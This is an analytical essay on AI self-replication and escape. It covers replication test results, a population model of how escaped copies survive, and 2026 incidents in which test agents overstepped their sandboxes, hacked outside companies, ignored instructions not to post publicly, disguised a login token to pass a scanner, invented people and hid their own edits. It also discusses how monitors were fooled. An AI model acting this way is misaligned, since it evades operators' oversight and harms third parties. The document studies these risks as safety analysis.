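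| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% |

Breaking into a server and making a working copy are different skills. Claude Opus 4 took control of the server in all 36 of its runs, but it transferred the weights in only 8 and produced a working copy in 2. Nine months later, Opus 4.6 could not improve on that perfect record of breaking in, but it was far better at copying. OpenAI's models also improved, from no working copies with GPT-5 in August 2025 to a 33% success rate with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Model size did not reliably predict success. Qwen3.6-27B, the smallest model in the table, produced working copies more often than a model more than four times as large.

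The copies could also make copies. Air and colleagues set up four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, each with a different flaw, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first. It broke into the second and installed itself there, the new copy did the same to the third, and the next copy did the same to the fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers ended it while the last copy could still continue.

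The targets were easy, however. Each had a single simple flaw, no defences such as intrusion detection, and login details stored where an intruder could find them. Each also had a graphics processor powerful enough to run the model, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues did not test whether an agent could find such machines itself, and they think finding them is probably the main obstacle to replication outside a test environment. Experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using such agents to automate known hacking techniques than about AI getting out of control on its own.

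These results make some of the earlier judgements out of date. The best models no longer usually fail to copy themselves onto a new computer, at least when it is undefended. The rating of "speculative" no longer fits a single act of replication either, because agents have now completed the whole sequence, including the break-in. Nobody has yet shown that the copies can survive for long when people are looking for them, so Uuk and colleagues are still right on that point.

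Developers have given autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies. As Air and colleagues recount, Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards but removed it from those thresholds in the 2026 version of its policy. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not delay releases.

### Copying when nobody has asked for it

A model that can multiply would not necessarily do so. In the experiments so far, researchers nearly always told the agent to copy itself. Zhang, Yu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 21 models without that instruction in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025). In one scenario, an agent managed an online service that ran on copies of its own model. It had to keep response times below 50 milliseconds as demand rose, and could do so by starting more copies. Each model had ten trials.

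Most of the models started copies of themselves, which was a reasonable way to do the task, but Zhang and colleagues were more interested in whether they started more than the task required. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both copied themselves in every trial. Claude made 20 copies in total and never exceeded the required number, while Qwen made 66 and exceeded it every time. Across all the scenarios, more than half of the models showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled copying.

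They then forbade the agents to use the cluster's resources, a ban that conflicted with the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself, and OpenAI's o4-mini copied itself in only 20% of trials, down from 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 still copied itself in every trial, and Qwen3-32B in 90%.

The Shanghai agent's copying is evidence of carelessness about limits, but little evidence of skill. The agent only had to issue a command, and the cluster's software made the copy. The operator could have removed the extra copies just as easily. The UK AI Security Institute looked for evidence that models replicate without being prompted to, and had found none by late 2025. That is compatible with the Shanghai result, because making more copies there was an obvious way to do the assigned work.

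Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) put most models of July 2025 in a green zone for self-replication, suitable for routine use with monitoring. It put certain reasoning models in a yellow zone, which calls for tighter controls, and none in the red zone, where development or deployment should stop. Those ratings predate the steep rise in copying between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, so they are a poor guide to current models.

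### Staying in operation against people who are looking

The best evidence on whether an escaped model could stay in operation comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which found that agents in February and March 2026 could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not highly robust ones. The agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, as in rewriting a program or searching for security flaws. METR attributes the lack of robustness to their significantly weaker strategic judgement, stealth and ability to anticipate an adversary, which a model needs when someone is trying to find it and shut it down.

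A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model and trying to get past the company's monitoring. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR believes the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes. The most advanced models did their hard reasoning in readable text, much like those notes, so METR thought it would be very hard for current models to defeat the monitors.

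That protection depends on who the defenders are. A developer can read the reasoning of an agent running in its own datacentre. If the agent gets a working copy onto a stranger's server, the developer can no longer read that copy's reasoning, and the server's owner may not know there is anything to read. METR's finding is about models facing the defenders best placed to stop them, so it does not show that a copy elsewhere would be equally fragile. METR also acknowledges that companies could have withdrawn from the exercise without public notice, and that it left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions.

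Models of similar general ability can differ in how well they avoid detection. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored 13 models on misaligned motive, ability to cause harm and ability to evade monitoring, and multiplied the three scores together. They also ran 400 simulated cases, in which a model failed if it completed a harmful task and the AI model monitoring it did not notice. The combined score had a correlation of 0.84 with the failure rate. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini failed more often, which Huang and colleagues link to monitoring evasion. A rule based on general capability scores would have treated the two models alike.

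Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI systems still lacked the capabilities for loss of control. They also found that leading systems struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows, and that coding agents could reliably complete only some tasks of about half an hour. A model that cannot correct its own mistakes is unlikely to run unattended for months. METR's evidence from the following weeks suggests that models were already improving in this respect, at least on work that is easy to check. Weakness at stealth and strategy is therefore a better reason to doubt that those models could have survived for long after escaping.

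### A simple population model

A model that is bad at hiding may still last if it copies itself faster than people remove the copies. A simple calculation shows how hiding and copying combine. Its numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real escape.

Suppose each running copy makes *b* new copies a month on average, and defenders remove copies at an average rate of *d* per copy per month. If *d* is 1, a copy lasts one month on average. If *b* is less than *d*, each copy makes fewer than one new copy on average before defenders remove it, and the population eventually dies out. If *b* is greater than *d*, the population may grow indefinitely, but it may also die out by chance while there are only a few copies.

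Let *q* be the probability that the descendants of a single copy all die out, along with the copy itself. The next thing to happen to the copy is either removal or reproduction. Removal comes first with probability *d*/(*b* + *d*), and then the line is finished. Reproduction comes first with probability *b*/(*b* + *d*), and then there are two copies, whose lines both die out with probability *q*². So:

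*q* = *d*/(*b* + *d*) + *q*² × *b*/(*b* + *d*)

The equation has two solutions, 1 and *d*/*b*. When *b* is greater than *d*, the probability of dying out is the smaller one, *d*/*b*. If *b* is 1.2 and *d* is 1, that is 1/1.2, or about 0.83, so the line of a single escaped copy will probably die out. If ten copies of the same model escape and face the same defenders, the probability that all ten lines die out is 0.83 to the tenth power, or about 0.16, so the model will probably survive.

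A few failed escapes are therefore poor evidence that a model is too weak to persist. At these rates, five separate escapes by single copies would all die out about 40% of the time. An observer who saw all five fail might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the model could not persist.

A population that is bound to die out can also take a long time to do so. Suppose *b* is 0.8, *d* is 1 and a thousand copies are running. Defenders are removing copies faster than the copies can replace themselves, yet there is about an even chance that at least one will still be running after 28 months. A model that cannot multiply might last even longer if nobody removes it. The agent on the rented server makes no copies, but its removal rate could be close to zero if its host ignores complaints.

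*b* is roughly the number of suitable servers that a copy finds in a month multiplied by its chance of installing itself on each one. In the experiments, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in a third of its attempts. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. If defenders removed half of all copies within ten days and continued at the same rate, *d*, the removal rate, would be about 2 a month. Qwen3.6-27B would then have to find just over six suitable servers a month to replace itself. Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded in only 6% of attempts at the third step of a chain, would have to find more than 30. Even six could be hard to find, because each would need a powerful processor and an exploitable flaw. Most would probably also be better defended than the servers in the experiment, which would lower the success rate.

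The calculation assumes that the copies survive or fail independently. If they all rely on the same security flaw or payment account, defenders might remove all ten at once, and the probability of extinction would be higher than 0.16. The calculation also leaves out changes over time. Growth would slow as the copies used up the limited supply of vulnerable servers, and defenders might work harder once they noticed the spread. But *b* could rise if the copies improved after escaping.

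Calling a model "too weak to persist" is therefore a claim about that model in a particular situation. It means that, against the defenders of the time, each copy makes fewer than one new copy on average before someone removes it, and that the last copy disappears reasonably soon, even if as many copies escape at once as plausibly could. The claim needs a date, because defences change and better tools can make an old model more effective. A low score on a general test would not establish it, and neither would small size, since Qwen2.5-14B could copy itself when it had access to a computer. We don't know whether Qwen3.6-27B, which anyone can download, is too weak to persist, because nobody has measured how many suitable servers it could find or how quickly their owners would remove it.

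## The escapes of 2026 under each rule

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had acted against outside organisations or people without permission. Most of the agents were taking hacking tests, and in the cases with detailed public accounts, the testers had switched off some of the safeguards that released models have. As far as those accounts show, none of the incidents was a catastrophe under either rule, because the operators could stop the agents once they found out.

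### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The most serious case arose from a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI gave the test to GPT-5.6 Sol and to an internal research model of similar scale, which it had trained to work persistently and collaborate with other agents. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access. But the sandboxes shared an internal service for installing software, and the agents misused it to reach the internet and one another.

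The trouble had begun two months earlier, in training runs. OpenAI's technical report and its shorter summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), give these dates:

- 12 May: an agent leaves a note in the software service, asking other agents for a missing file.
- 26 May: agents use the service to reach the internet. An internal team notices some of this activity at around the same time.
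- 26 June to 5 July: agents gain administrator access to the service and overload it. OpenAI takes it offline.
- 8 July: agents get back onto the internet through the rebuilt service and start a new message board.
- 11 to 13 July: agents break into Hugging Face.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the break-in.
- 19 July: a security alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests.
- 20 July: OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and informs Hugging Face.
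- 21 July: OpenAI discloses its role publicly.

Disclosure therefore came 13 days after the agents returned to the internet, and eight weeks after they first reached it without permission.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they worked out how to produce the hidden strings, but they believed the automated scorer would reject a string obtained the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how strings were obtained, so the attack gained them nothing. Their goal also did not require them to keep running after the test.

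The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories along with passwords and some private data. OpenAI found that the agents had also used four accounts on outside services, but reported no effect on its own customers' data. OpenAI's timeline of key events doesn't include any copying of model weights out of the company.

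Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own servers. OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice. After an alert on 27 June, its staff found that the agents had misused the software service, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The alert of 19 July concerned separate activity inside OpenAI's network. OpenAI began ending the tests about five and a half hours later. By the end of the next day, it had blocked new tests and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down everything that used the research model's family, though on 29 July it found and shut down one more version.

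Much of the disruption was to OpenAI's own research. The company rebuilt the affected systems and paused some training, and in late August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold. Little of this was needed to regain control, since stopping the agents had taken about a day. OpenAI was mostly trying to prevent a repeat of what it called a "warning shot".

### A model that posted its results in public

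OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a separate incident with the internal model that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The model was taking part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Where earlier models had given up, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then made the submission.

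OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cited it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI could no longer withdraw the idea, so an escape can have an irreversible effect even when the escaped system is easy to switch off. In this case the effect was harmless and probably useful.

In another task, the same model disguised a login token to get it past a security scanner. OpenAI paused internal access because of such incidents, then restored limited access after adding a monitor that reviews whole sessions and can pause them. In July, OpenAI said it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. It did not report any copying of weights.

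OpenAI attributes the model's behaviour to "persistence", meaning that the model keeps trying when something blocks it. Persistence has a different meaning in the two rules, since a model that keeps trying can still stop as soon as its operator closes the session.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in transcripts that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

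All four happened in exercises built by the same outside firm, Irregular. Anthropic's prompts told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Each run involved one agent and lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic's September assessment covers four models:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in January, was unable to abort its task and then broke into third parties' systems.
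- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Over four runs it obtained passwords and several hundred rows of live data, and it deleted records. It recognised that the company was real but carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed before the package registry removed it about an hour later. One system belonged to a security company. The model used that company's passwords to enter its database.
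- An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost contact with its target and scanned roughly 9,000 others. It broke into one company's systems, then stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

The research model may have stopped by luck. When Anthropic reran the end of the episode many times, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. But when Anthropic edited the instructions to include a command for abandoning a broken task, the model always used it within four turns of losing its target.

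Nobody noticed any of the four incidents while they were happening. Neither of the first two companies Anthropic reached had detected the intrusion, and the January incident went undiscovered for about seven months. Anthropic said that in the first three incidents, Claude had neither copied itself out nor deliberately tried to escape. Anthropic found no sign in any of the four that the model had tried to conceal its actions or pursued a goal beyond its assigned task.

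These incidents were escapes in the sense that the agents acted beyond the limits Anthropic intended, but none of its prompts specified which systems were off limits. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had explained away strong evidence that they were on the real internet and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

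### The tests at the UK AI Security Institute

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Both were among the most capable models of the time, so a threshold based on general capability would probably have treated them alike, even though Mythos 5 misbehaved more often.

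In the most serious incident, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several people to persuade a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Anthropic's finding that Claude had not concealed anything does not cover this incident, which the company had not yet assessed.

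AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and ended every run within about an hour. AISI found no harm, but warned that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided, and by alert people rather than technical barriers. AISI does not describe any copying of weights. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI reported the incident on 4 August, a week after discovering it.

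AISI says that no model escaped its sandbox, because the agents had deliberately been given internet access and none of them attacked AISI's own systems. Under the broader definition, the agents still escaped, because they went beyond the limits of the exercise. AISI had not specifically told them to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear with earlier models that they needed to be told.

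### Meta and Google

Less is public about the other two developers. Meta said on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during cybersecurity testing. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributed the incident to a configuration error. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the model behaved much like the models in earlier incidents at other companies, and promised a full retrospective.

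In May, Google's Gemini models entered the systems of three companies during a test run by Irregular, the firm that also built Anthropic's exercises. Kerns (2026) wrote in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that the models had reportedly retrieved no information. Google learned of the incident at the end of July and judged that it did not need to disclose it, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google confirmed the incident in September, after the Wall Street Journal reported it.

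### Whether any of the agents persisted

Both rules apply only to an AI system that runs without its operators' permission and that the operators cannot stop. In the detailed cases, the operators had started the agents themselves, so the agents had permission to run, though not to do what they went on to do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face planted code on its servers, but that code took its instructions from models running at OpenAI, so it could receive no more from them once OpenAI ended the tests.

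Ending a test was also enough to stop the agents. OpenAI and AISI ended their tests when they discovered the escapes. Anthropic never had to, because its runs were over before anyone looked at them. Anthropic took a long time to discover the January incident, which shows that its monitoring was poor, but the agent ran for no more than 34 hours.

Asking an agent to stop might have been less effective than switching it off. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with an added reminder to leave outside systems alone. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came right before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. If the operator can still end the process, a model that ignores the reminder does not persist in the relevant sense.

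The Hugging Face case comes closest to persistence. On 5 July OpenAI took the misused service offline and then rebuilt it, which wiped the agents' message board. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, which supplied the agents that resumed the activity. By 8 July agents were back on the internet and had a new board. OpenAI had been repairing a service, not trying to stop the agents, and the leaders in charge of the repair did not understand what the agents had been doing.

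A way of behaving carried over from before the repair. The research model had gone through training while the first message board existed, and OpenAI found that unauthorised communication became more common over one of the training runs that contributed to the model. Agents also left material for their successors. On 19 July, agents built on a different internal model found some of this material and used it to regain administrator access. At AISI, too, one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

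An unauthorised project can therefore outlast the agents that began it, even if each agent runs for a limited time and with permission. If the succession of agents counts as one system, that system survived OpenAI's first, poorly informed repair but not the second, which OpenAI made once it understood the problem. Whether the Hugging Face case counts as persistence depends on how hard operators must have tried to stop the agents.

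Someone might use "persistent" more loosely, for an agent that kept acting without permission for hours or days while its operators failed to notice. The table shows each rule's result under the strict reading, where operators must be unable to stop the agent, and under this looser one. "Yes" means the rule counts the case as a catastrophe.

| Case | Any-escape rule, strict | Capability rule, strict | Any-escape rule, loose | Capability rule, loose |
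|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | No, unless surviving the first repair is enough | The same, and only if the models exceed the level | Yes | If the models exceed the level |
| OpenAI model in the training contest | No | No | No, OpenAI acted quickly | No |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | No | No | Yes | If it exceeds the level |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | No | Yes | If it exceeds the level |
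| Claude Mythos 5 at Anthropic | No | No | Yes | If it exceeds the level |
| Anthropic's research model | No | No | Yes | If it exceeds the level |
| Agents at AISI | No | No | Yes, until 28 July | If the models exceed the level |
| Meta's model | Probably not | Probably not | Unclear | Unclear |
| Google's Gemini models | Probably not | Probably not | Yes | If they exceed the level |

On the strict reading of "persistent", both rules lead to the same verdict in every clear case. Each of these cases fails the persistence test, so an analyst can reach the verdict without knowing how capable the model was. On the loose reading, most of the verdicts under the any-escape rule change. Two people who disagreed about whether the Mythos 5 incident was a catastrophe might therefore both accept the any-escape rule but mean different things by "persistent".

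A model's capability affects whether its escape counts as a catastrophe only if the analyst adopts the loose reading. The rules would then be most likely to give different results for the January incident, which involved the oldest of the Claude models. If the stated capability level lay between early Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5, the capability rule would exclude the January break-ins but count the malicious package. Oddly, the loose reading combined with the any-escape rule would count Google's incident as a catastrophe, although the models reportedly took nothing and Google did not think a public statement was necessary.

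### Evidence about weaker models

The two rules lead to different conclusions about a weak model that nobody can stop, but none of these incidents involved one. Even the oldest of the models was strong by the standards of the replication experiments, in which the released version of Opus 4.6 usually succeeded.

The incidents also cannot show how often a persistent escape leads to great harm, since none of the escapes clearly persisted. The limited damage is not very reassuring either, because it depended partly on a maintainer who rejected suspicious code, a package registry that removed malware within an hour, and Hugging Face's own security team. The same models could have done more damage if the response had been slower.

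The best-documented case involving agents left running or open models is the nine-day message relay in *Agents of Chaos*. It fails the strict test under both rules because the agents' owner could end it. The DeepSeek-based attack on a European telecom company was misuse, and the small Qwen model that copied itself across four countries was following researchers' instructions. None of these three cases resembles the agent on the rented server.

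Such escapes may have happened without being reported. Anthropic found its incidents by searching an enormous archive of its own tests, and still missed one the first time. A person who runs an open model on a rented machine may keep no records, and has less reason to publish any they do keep. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, but those agents came from major developers too. In September, volunteers found agent activity on public websites, mostly without learning who was behind it, and this activity might include a weaker model that nobody controls.

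## The argument for counting every escape

The incidents of 2026 cannot settle the dispute between the two rules, because none of them involved a weak model that its operators were unable to stop. The case for the any-escape rule therefore rests mainly on argument. It has four premises:

- An AI system that nobody can stop has removed the safeguard on which all the others depend.
- A model that is weak today may become part of something strong later.
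- A capability threshold encourages the party responsible for an escape to argue that its model fell below it.
- Outsiders can apply a simple rule at once.

The premises about safeguards and later strength concern danger. They would be enough to justify the rule if they showed that every persistent escape was likely to lead to great harm. If they hold only for some escapes, the rule will also count some harmless agents, and its defenders need the premises about thresholds and simplicity to justify this. Even if all four premises are true, they show only that analysts should stipulate escape as the endpoint.

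### Losing the ability to stop it

A developer can limit a deployed model by reading its transcripts, blocking its accounts, taking away its tools or retraining it. Nearly all of these measures work only while the developer controls the computer the model runs on. With that control, the developer can also switch the model off if another measure fails. OpenAI's monitoring failed for weeks before the Hugging Face attack, but stopping the agents took about a day. After a persistent escape, the developer no longer has this option, so people may be unable to correct a fault they discover later.

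Some advocates of regulation would ban AI systems that people can't shut down, regardless of the systems' capabilities. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign for an international agreement on what AI must never do, gives a "termination principle" as an example of a possible prohibition. This principle would prohibit developing any AI system that people could not shut down immediately after losing meaningful control of it. It comes from the Universal Guidelines for AI, a 2018 statement by experts and civil society groups, and applies to AI systems of any capability.

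The objection is that a safeguard is worth only as much as the harm it prevents. *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), an essay about agents that copy themselves, describes how police forces from eight countries seized the servers of the malware Emotet and made arrests in 2021, yet it was spreading again within a year. Emotet was costly, but few people would call its mere persistence a catastrophe. Even if the developer can't switch off an escaped agent, hosting companies, banks and software maintainers can all act against it without the developer's help. A maintainer did so in the summer of 2026 by refusing malicious code.

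Defenders of the rule can reply that Emotet did what its developers designed it to do, while an AI agent decides its own next step and may have capabilities its former operators don't know about. An off switch lets operators stop a model they have misjudged, so losing it is a good reason to take any persistent escape seriously. But how much the loss matters depends on the chance that the model is more dangerous than it looked, or becomes so. If a model is certain to remain harmless, that chance is zero, and losing the off switch does very little harm. The premise about safeguards therefore cannot support the any-escape rule unless weak models can grow strong after they escape.

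### How a weak model could become stronger

An escaped agent could improve in at least four ways. Someone could retrain its model, it could acquire better tools, defenders could unintentionally select for the copies best at surviving, or it could replace its model with a better one.

The agent, or a person who found a copy of it, might change the model's weights by training it further on examples of successful hacking. The main obstacle is money. *AI Replication* (Rohlf, 2024) estimates that an agent could earn enough from freelance work and rewards for reporting software flaws to keep running, and even to fine-tune its model for narrow purposes. It probably could not pay for the computing power and data needed to train a new model. Ransomware might bring in enough, since the average payment in 2024 was about $5 million, but crime on that scale attracts the police.

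*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest in the research literature to the premise about later strength. It describes agents that copy their own software onto the internet, acquire resources and keep improving. Such agents might be "like ticking time bombs", extremely dangerous only after months or years. However, Clymer and colleagues are describing only agents that can reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with help from at most a handful of people. They define catastrophic capabilities as the ability to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The agents may also need a lot of computing power, since the definition allows up to 100 times what leading developers use for training. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that AI may never reach this point.

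The time-bomb argument might apply to a model that is harmless when it escapes if the model is poor at hacking but excellent at AI research, but not if it is poor at both. The argument is therefore a reason to include skill at AI research in a capability threshold, but a much weaker reason to have no threshold at all.

An escaped agent could improve without any change to its model's weights, because its performance depends partly on the software around the model, such as programs for planning, searching and storing notes. Much of this software is free, and the agent could download new versions as volunteers released them. Better tools close the elicitation gap, which is the difference between what a model does in tests and what it is capable of doing. A developer who tested a model with one year's tools might therefore underestimate what it could do with the next year's. Tools help less if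 the model loses track of its task or cannot understand the results they return.

Selection could make a population of agents better at surviving even if no agent was trying to improve. This requires that copies differ, that they pass their differences on to their own copies, and that defenders remove some kinds faster than others. A copied file of weights is normally identical to the original, so selection can have little effect on the weights unless someone retrains them. An agent's instructions and memory files change much more often.

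Under the illustrative rates from the earlier population model, the chance that an escape leads to a surviving line depends heavily on the size of the initial population. Suppose each agent makes 0.8 copies a month and defenders remove agents at a rate of 1 a month, so the population is bound to die out unless its copying rate rises. A thousand agents will make about 4,000 copies before they disappear. Suppose also that one copy in 1,000 has a change to its files that raises its copying rate to 1.2. About four such copies will appear, each with a one in six chance of founding a line that survives. The chance that at least one line survives is just under 50%. If the escape begins with a single agent, the chance is only about 1 in 1,500.

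Nobody knows whether changes that helpful would occur as often as once in a thousand copies. Selection also favours agents that survive, which may not be the ones that do the most harm. An agent that paid for its servers and avoided attention might outlast one that attacked hospitals. *Personality Self-Replicators* adds that the underlying model limits how far selection can go, because no set of instructions will turn a poor model into a brilliant one. An agent can get past that limit only by changing its model.

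### Agents that leave their weights behind

*Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents that can do that. They are like the agents people build with OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework. Each has three parts: a general program that anyone can download, a language model that the program usually reaches over the internet, and a few text files containing the agent's instructions, character and memories. Only the text files are unique to the agent, and they take up about 50 kilobytes.

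In the essay's simplest example, a user named Alice tells her agent to copy itself to a cloud company. While she sleeps, the agent uses her login details to create a server, downloads OpenClaw, copies its own text files across and starts a second agent with the same character and aims. Even with a long history, the files total about a megabyte, a millionth of the size of a large model's weights, and upload in about a second. Both agents send their requests to the same commercial model, so no weights have moved. The UK AI Security Institute had already allowed for this kind of copying in RepliBench, its set of replication tests.

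Alice's example is harmless because she asked for the copy and can delete it. The essay's greater concern is agents whose owners have stopped monitoring them, or that run on a network designed so that nobody can remove them. Such an agent depends on outside services, so a hosting company can close its server, a model provider can refuse its requests, and a bank can freeze its money. Model providers had particular power in early 2026, because few companies offered the sophisticated models needed to keep an agent going for long. But an agent can switch to another provider, or to an open model on a machine it rents, and keep its memories and accounts.

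This makes it unclear which model the capability rule should measure. Suppose the agent on the rented server escapes in January with a small model that fails every test of dangerous ability. In July a company publishes the weights of a much stronger model, and the agent downloads them and restarts with its old files. If the rule measures the model that escaped, the case will never count as a catastrophe, but if it measures the model in use, the case will start to count in July, although nothing has escaped since January and perhaps nobody has noticed the change.

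A third analyst might measure the best model that the agent is likely to obtain while it survives. This is the best approach because a threat model should trace what could follow from an event, but it requires forecasting what companies will publish. If open models keep improving, the forecast will eventually exceed any fixed capability level. The capability rule would then count every agent that could survive long enough and switch to a newer model. It would still exclude an agent that could not switch or that defenders would soon remove.

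A serious objection to this argument is that once a company publishes a dangerous model, criminals can run it deliberately, with more money and better planning than a stray agent has. The agent is just one more user of a model that everyone can use, so the escape in January adds very little to the danger created by publication. Defenders of the any-escape rule can answer that police can arrest or deter criminals but not an agent without an owner, and that thousands of agents with established accounts might all upgrade in the same week. That answer has some force for a large population of agents, but little for a single agent on a single server.

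*Personality Self-Replicators* does not support the any-escape rule either. It compares these agents to computer viruses, which waste people's money and time but do not threaten civilisation, and describes them as a less likely source of truly catastrophic risk than true rogue AI. It predicts scams, spam and wasted computing power. It adds that the distinction between agents and models may blur as models improve, which would increase the danger.

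The discussion around *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, also raises the possibility that a model might prioritize preserving a message or goal over preserving its own weights, and pass it to another model that is easier to copy. This is speculation, but the summer's incidents include a faint parallel. At OpenAI, agents built on one model used material that agents built on another had left behind. OpenAI had started all of the agents, however, so the material did not have to reach a new model without human help.

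### The 2024 exchange on LessWrong

In a 2024 LessWrong post written with Epiphanie Gedeon, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety warned that people were neglecting autonomous replication and adaptation. Segerie argued that a system with full adaptation, able to hide and resist shutdown, would be past the point of no return. In this scenario, people would share copies of the original model that nobody could delete. The agent could lie dormant on home computers and would need to survive in only one place to spread again. Shutting down the internet to remove it would stop food from reaching cities. Segerie estimated a 60% chance that such a system would set off a gradual, irreversible loss of control.

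Segerie was less worried about earlier systems. The first versions would probably be "very dumb", and people could stop them if they caused enough disruption, though Segerie doubted that society would respond competently. Segerie's main claim therefore supports counting every escape by a system that can adapt fully, which a weak model by definition cannot do. Gedeon's view was closer to counting every escape. Gedeon was unsure whether escaped agents would keep improving or stagnate, but feared that even a first agent with only a slight ability to adapt would be extremely difficult to shut down.

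The leading reply came from Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, who did not find replication a compelling threat model. Escaped agents would have to operate at the fringes of society and constantly resist attempts to remove them. To remain relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading developers' models, with far less computing power. If they grew big enough to spend large sums of money, they would have to deceive the police as well. Ngo thought superintelligent systems could do all this, but that the danger from models at around human level was overrated. Meanwhile, companies would be deliberately deploying millions of other models, some for very sensitive work, and any of those might be misaligned too.

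Ngo also thought that people had misunderstood where the idea came from. He thought researchers had introduced autonomous replication mainly as a benchmark, because it was easy to measure and rose along with more dangerous abilities. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, partly agreed, but added that ruling out replication is a reasonable way to put a limit on the danger. Greenblatt's point supports testing for replication before release, but the usefulness of the test does not show that replication by a weak model is a disaster.

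Greenblatt worried most that if governments slowed the leading developers down, escaped agents could keep advancing and might overtake them. He guessed that powerful AI systems at large would make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20% less likely to work. Ngo replied that a world able to pause AI development could also restrict the computing power available to escaped agents.

Hjalmar Wijk, who later investigated the Hugging Face attack with Greenblatt and Ajeya Cotra, took a position between the two sides, on which an escape can be persistent without being very dangerous. Wijk argued that people might struggle to shut down every escaped agent of roughly human ability, even with a concerted effort, because many powerful processors are untracked, sellers often ask few questions, and agents could split into dozens or hundreds of independent cells. But Wijk expected defenders to be able to limit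 the agents' scale, and explicitly did not claim that fairly dumb agents would cause a massive disaster by replicating.

Ngo's argument about computing power is weaker if an escaped agent can replace its model with newer open ones. The agent would not have to pay for training, because the companies that publish the models have already paid. It would stay behind the leading developers, but the gap need not widen. During the exchange, Segerie conceded that evolution is slow compared with deliberate design, but argued that volunteers would keep making models smaller and easier to run, and that escaped agents would benefit.

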